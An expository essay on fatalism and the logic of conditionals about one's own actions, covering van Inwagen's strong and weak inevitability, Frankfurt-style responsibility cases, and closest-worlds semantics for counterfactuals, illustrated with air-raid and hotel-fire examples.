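# Conditionals about one's own actions: inevitability, open options and rational choice

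## Background: fate, determinism and conditionals

A person who believes that a bad event is coming may ask whether trying to stop it is worth the effort. Her answer depends on conditionals (sentences of the form "if A, then C"), and mostly on those about her own acts, such as "if I tried to stop it, it would happen anyway" or "if I did nothing, I would come to harm". Logicians and philosophers of language ask when such sentences are true. Writers on free will ask whether she could really perform the acts in the if-clauses, and decision theorists ask how she should use the conditionals to choose.

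In 1964 Michael Dummett discussed an example set in the Second World War, which Bledin works out in detail in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*. A Londoner is eating supper when the air-raid sirens sound. She can stay at the table or walk to a shelter. Let E be her death in the raid.

"E will happen" is a claim about what will in fact happen that night. It may be true only because she stays at the table instead of going to a shelter five minutes away that would have saved her.

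"E must happen" is a stronger claim than "E will happen". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* explains that "must" here means E is inevitable, not logically necessary, so nothing can now prevent E and, in particular, no one has the power to. Meyer (2016), in *Fatalism as a Metaphysical Thesis*, summarizes the difference between the claims as "won't isn't can't". Out of laziness or indifference, people fail to avoid things they could have avoided quite easily. The two claims are easy to confuse because "if E will happen, it must" sounds like the truism that, necessarily, if it is true that E will happen, then E happens. But the truism implies nothing about anyone's power to prevent E.

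"E would happen even if I tried to stop it" is different again, because it concerns what the speaker would do if she tried. Suppose that bombs are going to hit both her house and the nearer of two shelters, and that she would run to the nearer one. Then she would die even if she tried to escape, but her death is not something that must happen, since she would be safe in the farther shelter. Peter van Inwagen, in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), called such an event "weakly inevitable" if the person also cannot help not knowing what would prevent it, and kept "strongly inevitable" for what would happen no matter what she did. Without the word "even", the conditional does not imply that E will happen. If the only bomb is going to hit the nearer shelter, "if I tried to escape, I would die" is true of a woman who stays home and survives.

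Which of these claims people accept affects how they respond to threats. Conee observes in *Fatalism* that we worry about a threat we think is still open, but try to resign ourselves to a bad thing we think is fated. A woman who mistakenly infers "E must happen" from "E will happen" may resign herself to a death that a short walk would have prevented.

### Determinism and fatalism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* states the thesis as the claim that a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws, logically entails everything that happens afterwards. So in a deterministic world, nobody could act differently while the whole past and all the laws stayed the same. If the Londoner who stayed had gone to the shelter instead, either something earlier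 would have been different or some actual law would not have held. Several later arguments depend on which of these we suppose.

Determinism does not imply that anyone can predict the future. A finite creature in a deterministic world may be unable to compute what comes next, and parts of an indeterministic world may be highly predictable. Determinism is also different from the principle that every event has a cause, as Audi notes in a 1986 review, *van Inwagen, An Essay on Free Will*.

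Philosophers now usually use "fatalism", as van Inwagen does, to mean the thesis that no one can act otherwise than they do. An older definition is that whatever happens is unavoidable; *Fatalism* (2023), a lecture handout on van Inwagen's book, lists this among the senses he distinguishes. Meyer treats fate as a matter of degree. On his view, a person is fated to undergo something if she will undergo it and nothing she could do between now and then would prevent it, so some things may be fated for some people even though most things are not. A fate can also begin at a certain time. For example, after decades of chain-smoking, a man may reach a point where nothing he could do would save him from lung cancer, although he could once have avoided it by quitting.

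An event can be determined without being fated. Suppose that determinism is true, and that the state of the world a century ago, together with the laws, entails that a certain patient will fall ill, see a doctor, take a drug and recover. Her recovery is determined, but it comes about through the drug, and without the drug she would have died. So it is false that she would have recovered no matter what she did, and in that sense her recovery is not fated. *Compatibilist-Fatalism* quotes the philosopher R. E. Hobart, who drew the same contrast. For the fatalist, he wrote, "my morrow is determined no matter how I struggle", while for the determinist it is "determined through my struggle".

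Meyer argues that there can also be fate without determinism. If it is pure chance whether an event happens, no act would guarantee that it doesn't, and "luck isn't prevention". By that standard, an undetermined event is unavoidable. But this standard is demanding. Most people would think an act that halves the risk of death is worth doing, even though it doesn't guarantee survival.

The patient's case separates determinism from the idea that things happen no matter what we do, but it does not show that the patient could have stayed away from the doctor. That leaves fatalism in the modern sense unsettled, since it is a thesis about what people can do. As Meyer explains, whether she could have stayed away depends on how one reads "can". If she can do only what the actual past and the laws of nature leave possible, she could not have stayed away. On David Hume's weaker reading, she could have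 stayed away if she would have done so had she decided to. Philosophers still disagree about which reading matters for free choice.

### Material, indicative and counterfactual conditionals

The simplest conditional is the material conditional, which logicians invented. Read this way, "if A then C" is true whenever A is false or C is true. It amounts to "not-A or C", an equivalence that *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) traces to Whitehead and Russell's work of 1910. Its truth depends only on whether A and C are true, not on whether A has anything to do with C. That makes it easy to handle and well suited to mathematical proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, Gottlob Frege, who introduced the material conditional, admitted that it fits ordinary speech much less well. For example, if the Londoner stays at home, "if I go to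 the shelter, the war will end tonight" is true as a material conditional because she does not go.

Ordinary speakers use at least two other kinds. The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses, is a pair of sentences about the assassination of John F. Kennedy in 1963. One is "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did." The other is "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have."

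The sentence with "didn't" is an indicative conditional, a conditional about what is so if something is in fact so. To judge it, we keep our knowledge that somebody killed Kennedy and suppose that Oswald didn't. It follows that someone else did, so the sentence is true. The sentence with "hadn't" is a counterfactual, a conditional about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were so, whether or not it is. To judge it, we imagine that Oswald did not shoot and ask what would have happened, without assuming that Kennedy was still killed. If Oswald acted alone and nobody was waiting to take his place, Kennedy would have left Dallas alive, so the sentence is false.

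The example is usually credited to a 1970 paper by Ernest Adams, but Adams used a slightly different pair of sentences, and he called them justified and unjustified, not true and false. He did not think that conditionals could be true or false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* explain. Philosophers who think that counterfactuals have truth values mostly explain them using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been.

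Despite its name, a counterfactual can have a true if-clause. A doctor may say "if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have just these symptoms" as part of an argument that Jones did take arsenic. Similarly, someone who is still deciding whether to try can use the counterfactual "if I tried, I would fail", and may well go on to try.

The difference between indicatives and counterfactuals has practical consequences. Krzyżanowska's *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* (2018) describes Charlie, who is short of money, and his rich friend Bob, who has just spotted him in a Maserati showroom. Bob concludes that if Charlie buys a Maserati, he will be able to afford a five-star hotel. This is sensible given what Bob knows, because buying the car would be good evidence of wealth. But Charlie would be foolish to treat it as advice, since buying the car would leave him poorer and even less able to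 pay for the hotel. Many decision theorists conclude that people should rely on counterfactuals when choosing. Krzyżanowska, following Keith DeRose, replies that many indicatives are good advice ("if we take a cab, we won't be late for the concert") and that the task is to say which ones mislead.

People use two other forms of conditional when they doubt that an act is worth the trouble. One is "even if A, C". A speaker who says this means that C holds given A, and suggests that C also holds without A. Suppose that Suzy throws a rock at a window and shatters it while Billy is tying his shoes. Someone who says "Even if Billy hadn't tied his shoes, the window would have shattered" means that Billy's tying his shoes made no difference to the window.

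"Whether or not A, C" combines two conditionals, "if A, C" and "if not A, C". Bledin defends this reading, on which the hearer considers each alternative in turn. He notes that "Whether Rodrigo or Brenda is making dinner, we might need to order takeout" suggests that neither cook is reliable, while "We might need to order takeout" is acceptable even when one of them is excellent, as long as the other might be cooking. So if the Londoner says "I would die whether or not I went to the shelter", she commits herself to two claims, and someone who disagrees needs to refute only one of them. "No matter what I do" works the same way, with a conditional for every act open to the speaker.

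### Deliberation and expected utility

Deliberation is active thinking aimed at choosing between incompatible actions, which are called options. The Londoner has two options, going to the shelter and staying at the table.

She does not know what the bombers will do, but she has opinions about it. Decision theorists represent these by credences, degrees of belief between 0 (certain that it is false) and 1 (certain that it is true). They represent how good or bad an outcome is for her by a number, its utility. The expected utility of an act is then the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is:

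EU(act) = the sum, over all the possible states of the world, of (credence in the state, given the act) × (utility of the act in that state)

Bledin supplies numbers for the raid. There are three possible states: a large bomb falls nearby, which kills her wherever she is; a small bomb falls, which kills her only if she stays at the table; or no bomb falls. Living is worth 100, dying is worth −100, and the bother of going to the shelter costs 1. Her credence in each state is ⅓, whichever option she takes. With the states in that order:

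EU(go) = ⅓(−101) + ⅓(99) + ⅓(99) ≈ 32.3  
EU(stay) = ⅓(−100) + ⅓(−100) + ⅓(100) ≈ −33.3

So she should go. The effort of going lowers her utility by 1 in every state, while going adds 200 only if the bomb is small, because then the shelter saves her life. Going is therefore worthwhile as long as her credence in a small bomb is above 1 in 200. She can have good reason to go even if she thinks it very likely that nothing she does will matter. If she were certain that the shelter would make no difference, going would only lower her utility by 1.

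In this example her credences in the three states are the same for both acts. But when an act is evidence about the state of the world, as buying a Maserati is evidence of wealth, decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use in the average.

Expected utility depends on the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, describes a traveller in an Italian hotel who wants a hot shower. One tap is labelled "c" and the other is unlabelled. He takes "c" to mean "cold", turns the unlabelled tap and gets cold water, because the letter stands for *caldo*, Italian for "hot". On Bonanno's definition he chose rationally, even though he turned the wrong tap. He could have corrected his mistake by trying the other tap, but a person who runs to the wrong shelter may not have time to try another.

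A deliberator will take only one of her options, so to compare them she needs conditionals about acts that she will not perform. The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom Bonanno quotes, held that for this reason one cannot discuss decision making without counterfactuals. Bonanno thinks that material conditionals are enough, provided that we ask which of them the deliberator believes while she still regards every option as one she might take. If the Londoner in fact goes to the shelter, "if I stay, I will live" and "if I stay, I will die" are both true as material conditionals, so she cannot learn from their truth what would have happened if she had stayed. But while she still thinks she might stay, she can believe the second conditional without believing the first.

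## Strong and weak inevitability

Van Inwagen gives both definitions on page 25 of *An Essay on Free Will*. As Audi reports them, an event is strongly inevitable for a person if it would happen no matter what she did. An event is weakly inevitable for her if it is not strongly inevitable, but she would take the wrong measures if she tried to prevent it, and her ignorance of the right ones is strongly inevitable.

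In symbols, let A be the set of acts open to her at a time t, and write "a □→ E" for the counterfactual "if she did a, E would happen". Then E is strongly inevitable for her at t if and only if

- for every a in A, a □→ E.

E is weakly inevitable for her at t if and only if

1. for some a in A, it is false that a □→ E;
2. she tries to prevent E □→ she takes measures after which E still happens;
3. for every a in A, a □→ she does not know which measures would prevent E.

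Clause 3 repeats the definition of strong inevitability, with her ignorance in place of E. She could stop a weakly inevitable event, but she could do nothing to find out how.

Taken literally, the three clauses do not guarantee that E happens. In the earlier example, the woman survives by staying at home while the only bomb falls on the nearer shelter. She would have run to that shelter if she had tried to escape, and we can suppose that nothing could have warned her. All three clauses are therefore true of her death, even though it does not happen. Van Inwagen presumably did not want this result. According to the lecture handout on his book, he was examining the claim that every *future event* is inevitable, and a future event is one that is going to happen. So both definitions are best read as covering only such events.

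Clause 1 also needs clarifying. Suppose a drug cures a disease half the time, by chance. Then neither "if she took it, she would die" nor "if she took it, she would live" is true. Clause 1 is satisfied, although no act available to her would prevent her death. The mention of "right" measures suggests a stricter requirement, that some act *would* prevent E, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on.

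In the handout's version of clause 2, a person who tries to avoid E does something that *causes* E. Audi, and Marques in *Why fatalism is not a logico-semantic doctrine*, say instead that the person takes the wrong measures, which is a weaker condition. The difference matters for some of van Inwagen's own examples.

### Sunrise, Oedipus and a burning building

Tomorrow's sunrise is strongly inevitable for everyone alive. The handout raises the objection that the sun would not rise if someone flew there tonight and blew it up, and suggests that we count only physically possible acts. This restriction still seems too weak. It is physically possible for a human being to run a mile in four minutes, but a slow runner with four minutes to reach a shelter a mile away can't do it. The set A should contain only the acts that the person in question can do in her situation.

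If A contained only the one act that she will perform, every event that is going to happen would be strongly inevitable for her, since all of them happen when she performs that act. Whether determinism leaves only that act in A depends on how we read "can", which the definitions don't specify.

A should also include sequences of acts. Putting out a fire may require both fetching a hose and turning on the water, and neither would help alone. Meyer calls such a coordinated sequence a strategy. He adds that, in judging what is fated, we may have to leave out strategies that go against the person's overriding desires. The chain-smoker could avoid dying of lung cancer by killing himself first, but we would still say he was fated to die of it.

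Oedipus is a harder case. An oracle told him that he would kill his father. He believed that his father was the king of Corinth, so he left the city, and on the road he killed a stranger, Laius, who was his real father. The handout classifies the killing as only weakly inevitable, even though it may seem that he would have killed Laius whatever he did, because Oedipus could have avoided it but had no way of picking out the right course. If he had stayed in Corinth, he would not have met Laius on that road. His attempt to escape also helped to cause the killing, so he satisfies clause 2 on either wording.

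It is less clear that Oedipus satisfies clause 3. In Sophocles' play, he eventually learns who his parents were by questioning a messenger and an old shepherd. If he could have found these men before he left Corinth, his ignorance was not strongly inevitable, and so the killing was not weakly inevitable. To make it weakly inevitable, we have to add that no inquiry would have succeeded in time. If we instead tell the story so that the gods would have countered anything he tried, the killing is strongly inevitable. Meyer describes fates of this kind, in which a stronger opponent can counter every strategy, and compares the victim to a pug on a leash.

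Van Inwagen's less dramatic example is a person getting out of a burning building. Suppose a hotel has two staircases, and fire has cut off the left one but the right one is clear. A guest on the top floor cannot see or smell any difference between them, and if he tried to escape, he would take the left one because he came up that way. He will die in the fire. His death is weakly inevitable on Audi's wording, but probably not on the handout's, since the fire kills him and would also have killed him in his room. This is a good reason to prefer Audi's wording.

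If the room has a telephone and a night porter knows which staircase is clear, the guest could find out by calling. Clause 3 is then false and his death is no longer weakly inevitable, even if he would panic and run left without calling. Clause 3 therefore distinguishes people who cannot find out from people who could but wouldn't bother or think to.

Clause 3 must also be about what the guest knows while he is choosing. If he went down the right staircase, he would soon discover that it was clear, so it is not true that he would stay ignorant whatever he did. But he cannot discover this before he has to pick a staircase.

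### Trying and doing

"If I tried to prevent E, E would still happen" is true in both kinds of case, but for different reasons. If E is strongly inevitable, it would happen whatever the agent did, including trying to prevent it. If E is weakly inevitable, it would happen because, by clause 2, she would try in the wrong way. So if she learns only that her attempt would fail, she still does not know whether E is strongly or weakly inevitable. That depends on whether any act, including one she would not try, would prevent E.

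People can easily overlook such an act because they tend to treat "nothing I tried would work" and "nothing I could do would work" as the same claim. Trying to escape means acting with the aim of escaping, guided by one's beliefs, but an act can be effective without that aim. The hotel guest would survive if he happened to go down the right staircase to look for his coat. He is as able to walk down that staircase as the other one, and lacks only a reason to choose it. Similarly, a person who does not know the combination of a safe can turn the dial to the right numbers, though we would not ordinarily say that she can open the safe.

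If he would choose a staircase by tossing a coin, then it is true of neither staircase that he would take it if he tried to escape. Clause 2 is then false, and his death is not weakly inevitable. So an event is weakly inevitable only if something settles how the person's attempt would go, such as a habit or a piece of misleading evidence. A small change in the person can therefore remove the inevitability without any change in the fire.

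Knowing that an event is weakly inevitable for oneself can also be unstable. Suppose the guest learned that he would die if he tried to escape, that he would go left if he tried, and that one of the two staircases was clear. He could infer that the right staircase was clear, but then he would know which measure to take, and clause 3 would be false. An onlooker could know all of this without making clause 3 false. With a hundred staircases, the guest could too, since ruling out one would not tell him which of the others to take.

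### From some events to every event

Both kinds of inevitable event exist. The sunrise is strongly inevitable, and weakly inevitable events like the hotel fire surely happen too. But some events are inevitable in neither sense. A woman who is about to drink a cup of coffee could put the cup down, and she would do so if she tried to prevent herself from drinking it. Her drinking the coffee is therefore neither strongly nor weakly inevitable. Anyone who insists that it is inevitable has to deny that she can put the cup down, and the examples of sunrises and fires are no reason to deny that.

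Between "some" and "every" there are intermediate claims, and it matters in which order we put the people, events and times. Write W(E, x, t) for "E is weakly inevitable for person x at time t". The handout lists three claims:

- ∃E ∃x ∃t W(E, x, t): something is weakly inevitable for someone at some time.
- ∀x ∃E ∃t W(E, x, t): for everyone, there is something that is weakly inevitable at some time.
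- ∀x ∃E ∀t W(E, x, t): for everyone, there is something that is weakly inevitable at all times.

The hotel fire makes the first claim true. On the second, the handout agrees with van Inwagen that the claim is not absurd, but that there is no reason to believe it and that defending it would mean assuming a large and uniform coincidence. Take people's deaths as the events. Many of the people who will die tomorrow are healthy today. Suppose one of them will step in front of a bus on his way to work. If he feared for his life and tried to protect it, he might well stay in bed and survive, without ever knowing about the bus. His death would be weakly inevitable only if his precautions would fail to avoid the danger, and for everyone's death to be weakly inevitable, the same would have to be true of everyone's precautions.

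The third claim, which the handout leaves as an exercise, looks false. The guest's death is weakly inevitable while he stands at the top of the stairs. Once he is halfway down the left staircase and the fire has closed in behind him, nothing he could do would save him, so his death is strongly inevitable. By clause 1, an event cannot be both weakly and strongly inevitable at the same time. Most events reach a point at which it is too late to stop them, and no event that reaches such a point is weakly inevitable at every time before it happens.

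Strong inevitability is different. A single event, tomorrow's sunrise, is strongly inevitable for everyone (∃E ∀x). It follows that for everyone there is some event that is strongly inevitable (∀x ∃E), but the reverse does not follow. Every person's death becomes strongly inevitable for her at some time, but it doesn't follow that there is a single time at which everyone's death is strongly inevitable.

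We also have to say for whom an event is inevitable. Meyer imagines an infant who has fallen through the ice of a shallow pond. The infant can do nothing to avoid drowning, but a passer-by could wade in and lift him out. Meyer thinks it wrong to call the drowning the infant's fate. But if only what nobody could prevent counts as fate, we exclude the fates that a powerful opponent imposes, because the opponent could always change her mind. Van Inwagen's definitions avoid the problem by specifying the person for whom an event is inevitable. The drowning is strongly inevitable for the infant, even though the passer-by could easily prevent it.

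### Knowing how to avoid something, and avoiding it

Van Inwagen drew these distinctions to criticize the older definition of fatalism, used by the philosopher Richard Taylor, as the view that whatever happens is unavoidable. Van Inwagen instead defines fatalism as the view that people are unable to act otherwise as a matter of logic or of concepts. Marques defends Taylor's definition, partly by arguing that a doctrine's definition should not include the arguments for it. If everything were inevitable because God had decreed it, the world would surely be fatalistic, whether or not logic had anything to do with it. This seems fair as a point about the word "fatalism".

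His second argument concerns knowledge. Van Inwagen imagines that one of the people who will die by ten o'clock tomorrow evening somehow knows the hour and the cause. It is hard to believe that she would not know how to avoid it. Clause 3 is then false, and her death is not weakly inevitable. (It may still be strongly inevitable, if the cause is an incurable disease in its last stage.)

Marques replies that knowing how to avoid something does not guarantee avoiding it. Suppose the woman knows that poisoned wine is going to kill her, so she knows not to drink wine. She might still mistake the wine for something else, or eat a dish that the cook had seasoned with it. She might hit her head and forget the warning, or walk to the dinner table in her sleep. To be sure of escaping, she would have to know about all such accidents in advance, which Marques thinks would take something close to omniscience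 about the event.

Marques is right that someone can know the hour and cause of her death without knowing which precaution would work. If the poison is in the stew and she is looking out for a wine glass, she is as ignorant as the guest on the stairs. But she also knows the hour, so she could refuse all food and drink until ten o'clock had passed. Marques then needs the stranger accidents, such as the sleepwalking, but these show only that she *might* fail, and her death is inevitable only if she *would* fail. If some precaution would work and she could find out about it, her death is avoidable, however many ways she could bungle it. If no precaution would work, her death is strongly inevitable, and Marques says that he does not want to defend fatalism in that sense.

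To show that guaranteed failure makes sense, Marques compares the woman with a time traveller who goes back to kill his own grandfather before the grandfather has had children. Something has to stop the traveller, even if it is only a banana peel underfoot, because if he succeeded he would never have been born to make the trip, which is a contradiction. But there is no contradiction in the woman's not drinking wine. We get one only by adding that she will in fact die of it, and that shows only that she *won't* escape, not that she *can't*.

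Marques ends by proposing that an event is inevitable if and only if it is necessary in some sufficiently strong sense. He is unsure whether necessity under the laws of nature is strong enough, but he allows that it is in a world where nothing could override the laws. If such a world is deterministic, the recovery of the patient who took the drug was inevitable, even though she would have died without it. The word can be used this way, but this sense of it doesn't help someone decide whether to take the drug.

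### Inevitable outcomes that are one's own doing

Marques explains strong inevitability with the example of a person whose actions have no causal connection with what happens to her. The sunrise fits this description, but not every strongly inevitable event does. In Fischer and Ravizza's *The Inevitable* (1992), Sam tells his friend Jack that he is going to murder the mayor. Jack is pleased but worries that Sam might waver, so he has secretly put a device in Sam's brain. If Sam showed any sign of wavering, Jack would use the device to make him decide to kill the mayor and carry it out, and Sam could do nothing to stop it. Sam shoots the mayor for his own reasons, without wavering, and the device only monitors him.

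The mayor would have died no matter what Sam did, so his death was strongly inevitable for Sam, yet Sam brought it about. The same event can therefore fit both sides of Hobart's contrast between what happens "no matter how I struggle" and what happens "through my struggle", so the contrast does not divide all events into two groups.

Harry Frankfurt introduced cases of this kind in 1969 to attack the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an act unless he was able to act differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* points out, if no one ever has alternatives, the principle implies that no one is responsible for anything. Sam seems to be a counterexample to the principle, since he had no alternative and is plainly to blame.

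In his 1983 book, van Inwagen discussed a similar case in which Gunnar shoots Ridley while a third man, Cosser, stands ready to make him do it. As Fischer (1988) explains in a review of the book, van Inwagen holds that an event could not have had different causes and still been the same event. If Cosser had stepped in, Ridley would have died a different death. So Gunnar could have prevented the particular death that occurred, and he is responsible for it. He could not have prevented Ridley from dying in some way, but van Inwagen denies that he is responsible for the fact that Ridley died.

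Whether an event is strongly inevitable can therefore depend on how finely we describe it. Sam could have prevented the particular killing that took place by wavering, though the mayor would have been no better off. People who fear a threat usually have the coarser description in mind. The Londoner wants to survive the night, so being able to exchange one death for another would not comfort her.

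In 1997 van Inwagen proposed what he called the no-matter-what principle, which Fischer (1998) quotes in his reply in *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*. If something would have been the case no matter what free choices or decisions Alice had made, then it is plausible that she cannot be morally responsible for it. In the terms used here, people are not responsible for facts that were strongly inevitable for them. In van Inwagen's example, a man is supposed to take serum by boat to a village with the plague. He gets drunk and misses the boat, and hundreds of villagers die. But the boat hits a rock and sinks soon after leaving the dock, so the serum would never have arrived. He behaved badly, but he does not seem responsible for the deaths.

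Fischer agrees about the village but denies that the principle explains it. He imagines that Sam and Jack, each unaware of the other, shoot the mayor at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him, and neither man could have stopped the other. If Sam is not responsible for the fact that the mayor dies, because it would have happened anyway, then neither is Jack. Fischer finds it very hard to believe that two men could murder the mayor without anyone being responsible for the fact that he is dead. A defender of the principle can reply that each man is still responsible for his own shot and for the particular way in which the mayor died. Fischer anticipates this reply and thinks it is not enough, though he admits that he has no conclusive argument.

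He also explains why the principle is attractive. "The mayor is killed" and "the mayor had to be killed, one way or another" are different facts. Sam is not responsible for the second, since Jack arranged it. Anyone who confuses the two will conclude that Sam is not responsible for the first either.

If the principle is wrong, something else must explain why the drunk man is not responsible for the villagers' deaths. In 1988 Fischer suggested that a person may be responsible for a fact if something he freely does helps to explain it. Gunnar's shot helps to explain why Ridley dies, but not why he is mortal. Four years later Fischer and Ravizza found a case in which this gives the wrong answer. Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan cannot keep it away from the city, but she deflects it towards a less populated district. Her act helps to explain why the missile hits Washington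 where it does. If Sam's shot helps to explain why the mayor dies, then by the same standard Joan's act also helps to explain why the missile hits Washington at all, yet she is surely not responsible for that.

Their replacement test looks at the process that actually produced the outcome. It has two parts:

- Keep the kind of thinking that actually led to the act. Is there some possible situation in which the person has a reason to do something else, and does it for that reason?
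- Now suppose that she did this other thing, that events from the outside worked in the same way, and that no backup cause which in fact stayed idle came into play. Would the outcome have failed to occur?

Sam passes both parts. He was deliberating in the ordinary way and could have responded to a good enough reason to stop. If he had not fired and Jack's device had stayed idle, the mayor would have lived. Joan passes the first part but fails the second, because the missile was already on its way and would have hit the city whatever she did. The man who missed the boat also fails the second part, at least if we count the rock as part of what actually happened. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no exact rule for when two processes are of the same kind. They also set aside cases like the two simultaneous gunmen, where the other bullet is not idle, and say these need separate treatment.

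The test is based on what would have happened with the backup switched off. That makes sense for assigning blame afterwards, but it would be a bad way to decide what to do. If Sam had known about the device and wanted to save the mayor, he would have needed to know what would happen with it switched on.

Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, still defends the link between responsibility and alternatives, using an argument about advice. His friend Henry promises to feed van Inwagen's cat but goes to Camp David with the President instead, and the cat starves. If this is Henry's fault, there is something he should have done but didn't. If he should have fed the cat, then "you should feed the cat" would have been the right answer had he asked for advice. But that answer is right only if he was able to feed the cat. So if Henry was never able to act otherwise, the death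 is not his fault. Van Inwagen then adds Nellie, a neurosurgeon who would have changed Henry's mind if he had decided to stay at home, but who never needs to act. Van Inwagen accepts that "you should stay at home" is then no longer the right advice.

Many people will find it odd that Nellie, who does nothing, could make a difference to what Henry ought to do. But Van Inwagen's conclusion requires only that the person was able to act otherwise at some point, perhaps long before. He describes an ambulance driver who goes to the wrong address because he has taken methamphetamine. By then the driver is almost certainly unable to remember the right address, but he is still to blame because he took the drug voluntarily and knew what it did to him.

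The conclusion is also about what a person could have done, whereas the no-matter-what principle is about what would have happened. Each of the two gunmen who fire together could have held his fire, even though the mayor would have died anyway. The 2025 argument is therefore compatible with blaming both of them for the death, even though it was strongly inevitable for each.

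## How "if I tried, it would still happen" is evaluated

Both of van Inwagen's definitions consist of counterfactuals, so whether the hotel guest's death is strongly or weakly inevitable depends on what makes a counterfactual true, which is hard to explain. In 1947 Nelson Goodman pointed out that when we say "if I had struck this match, it would have lit", we assume that the match is dry and that the room contains oxygen, but not that the match stays unlit, although that is also a fact. Goodman wanted to say that we keep only the facts that would still hold if someone struck the match, but that uses one counterfactual to explain another.

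### The closest worlds

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) answered the question by comparing possible worlds. To evaluate P □→ Q:

1. Rank the possible worlds by how similar they are to the actual one.
2. Among the worlds in which P is true, find the most similar, or "closest".
3. P □→ Q is true if and only if Q is true in all of these.

If P is true in no possible world, the conditional automatically counts as true. Stalnaker assumed there is always exactly one closest P-world, while Lewis allowed ties.

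If "similar" had its everyday sense, far too many events would count as inevitable. Suppose the guest stays in his room and dies. A world in which he goes down the clear staircase and then dies in a freak accident is, overall, more like the actual world than one in which he lives for another forty years. By that standard, he would have died even if he had taken the clear staircase. Kit Fine raised a problem of this kind in 1975. If President Nixon had pressed the button that launches nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war, yet a world in which the button fails is much more like ours than one in which the war happens.

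Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranking of what counts towards closeness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in this order:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Maximize the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly.
3. Avoid even small violations of the laws.
4. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

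If the freak accident needs a small violation of the laws, the third rule counts against it, and by the fourth rule the matching death earns it little or nothing. As Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, describes the result, the relevant worlds are exactly like ours until shortly before the act, then diverge inconspicuously and obey our laws from there on. (Whether the divergence itself requires a different past or a broken law matters for the debate about determinism.)

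These rules do not fit every case. Edgington imagines a traveller who misses a flight because the car breaks down. The traveller tells the mechanic, "If I had caught that plane, I'd be halfway to Paris by now." The mechanic has just heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and replies that the traveller would be dead. He seems to be right, even though the crash was a rare chance event that happened after the traveller missed the plane. So we sometimes hold fixed later facts that the act would not have affected. But the mechanic's conditional could not have helped anyone decide whether to catch the plane, because a crash was very unlikely at the time of the decision.

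The burning hotel is simpler. The left staircase is blocked, the right one is clear, and the guest would go left because he came up that way. Three worlds matter:

| World | What the guest does | Outcome | Difference from the actual world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Stays in his room | Dies | None |
| w₁ | Tries to get out, goes left | Dies | He decides to try |
| w₂ | Tries to get out, goes right | Lives | He decides to try, and something makes him turn right |

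"If I tried to get out, I would fail" is true for him because he dies in w₁, the closest world in which he tries. "If I tried by the other exit, I would get out" is also true. He does not use the other exit in w₁, so the closest world in which he does is w₂, which is further away, and he lives there. The two conditionals do not conflict because they depend on what happens in different worlds.

### Adding to the if-clause

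The example shows that antecedent strengthening, the rule that would let us infer (P and B) □→ Q from P □→ Q, is invalid. Let T be "he tries to get out", R be "he takes the right staircase" and D be "he dies". Then T □→ D is true, but (T and R) □→ D is false. Lewis illustrated this with sequences in which each addition to the antecedent reverses the outcome. If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race; if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would have lost; if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg and were racing snails, I would have won.

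Weak inevitability depends on the failure of antecedent strengthening. An older theory, which C. I. Lewis developed in the 1910s, treats P □→ Q as a strict conditional, true only if Q is true in *every* relevant possible world in which P is true. Strict conditionals obey antecedent strengthening, so "If he tried, he would die" would require that he die however he tried, including by the right staircase. Clause 2 of the definition would then contradict clause 1 whenever the act that would save him was a way of trying. Deaths could be weakly inevitable only in odd cases in which trying was itself fatal, such as when a staircase would hold if he walked down to look for his coat but collapse if he ran down it to escape.

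A related mistake is to chain counterfactuals together:

- If he took the right staircase, he would be trying to get out.
- If he tried to get out, he would die.
- So if he took the right staircase, he would die.

In the hotel fire, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The second premise is about the closest worlds in which the guest tries to get out, and in those he goes left. A valid argument would need the premise "if he took the right staircase *and* was trying to get out, he would die", which is false. We can safely add a condition to an if-clause when that condition would be true anyway if the if-clause were true. Since the guest would go left if he tried, it does follow from the second premise that he would die if he tried and went left.

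Some philosophers still defend the strict conditional, partly because of an observation by the linguist Irene Heim. The two conditionals about the guest sound fine in the order above, but much worse in reverse: "If he tried by the right staircase, he would get out. If he tried to get out, he would fail." One explanation is that the range of relevant worlds grows during a conversation. We ignore the worlds in which he uses the right staircase until someone mentions it. After that we can't ignore them, so "if he tried, he would fail" stops being true. On this view the two conditionals are true only in different contexts, and we would have to change context between clauses 1 and 2 of the definition. Defenders of the closest-worlds account explain the problem with the reversed order differently, and the dispute is still open.

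### "Whatever I did" and "if I did something or other"

Suppose that the guest has three options: stay (S), go left (L) or go right (R). "Whatever I did, I would die" makes a separate claim about each:

(S □→ D) and (L □→ D) and (R □→ D)

"If I did something or other, I would die" is a single conditional with "or" in its if-clause:

(S or L or R) □→ D

The first is false, because he would live if he went right. The second is trivially true, because he is in fact going to do one of the three things. The if-clause is therefore true in the actual world, which is the closest world to itself, and in the actual world he dies. On both Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts, "if I did something or other, E would happen" is true whenever E is going to happen. Anyone who confuses it with "whatever I did, E would happen" mistakes a prediction that E will happen for a claim of strong inevitability.

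The same confusion can arise when the guest thinks only about escape. "If I went down one staircase or the other, I would die" is true, because he would go down the left one. If he takes this to be true of each staircase, he will conclude that going down the right one would kill him too. He will then think his death is strongly inevitable, when it is only weakly inevitable, and may not look for a way out.

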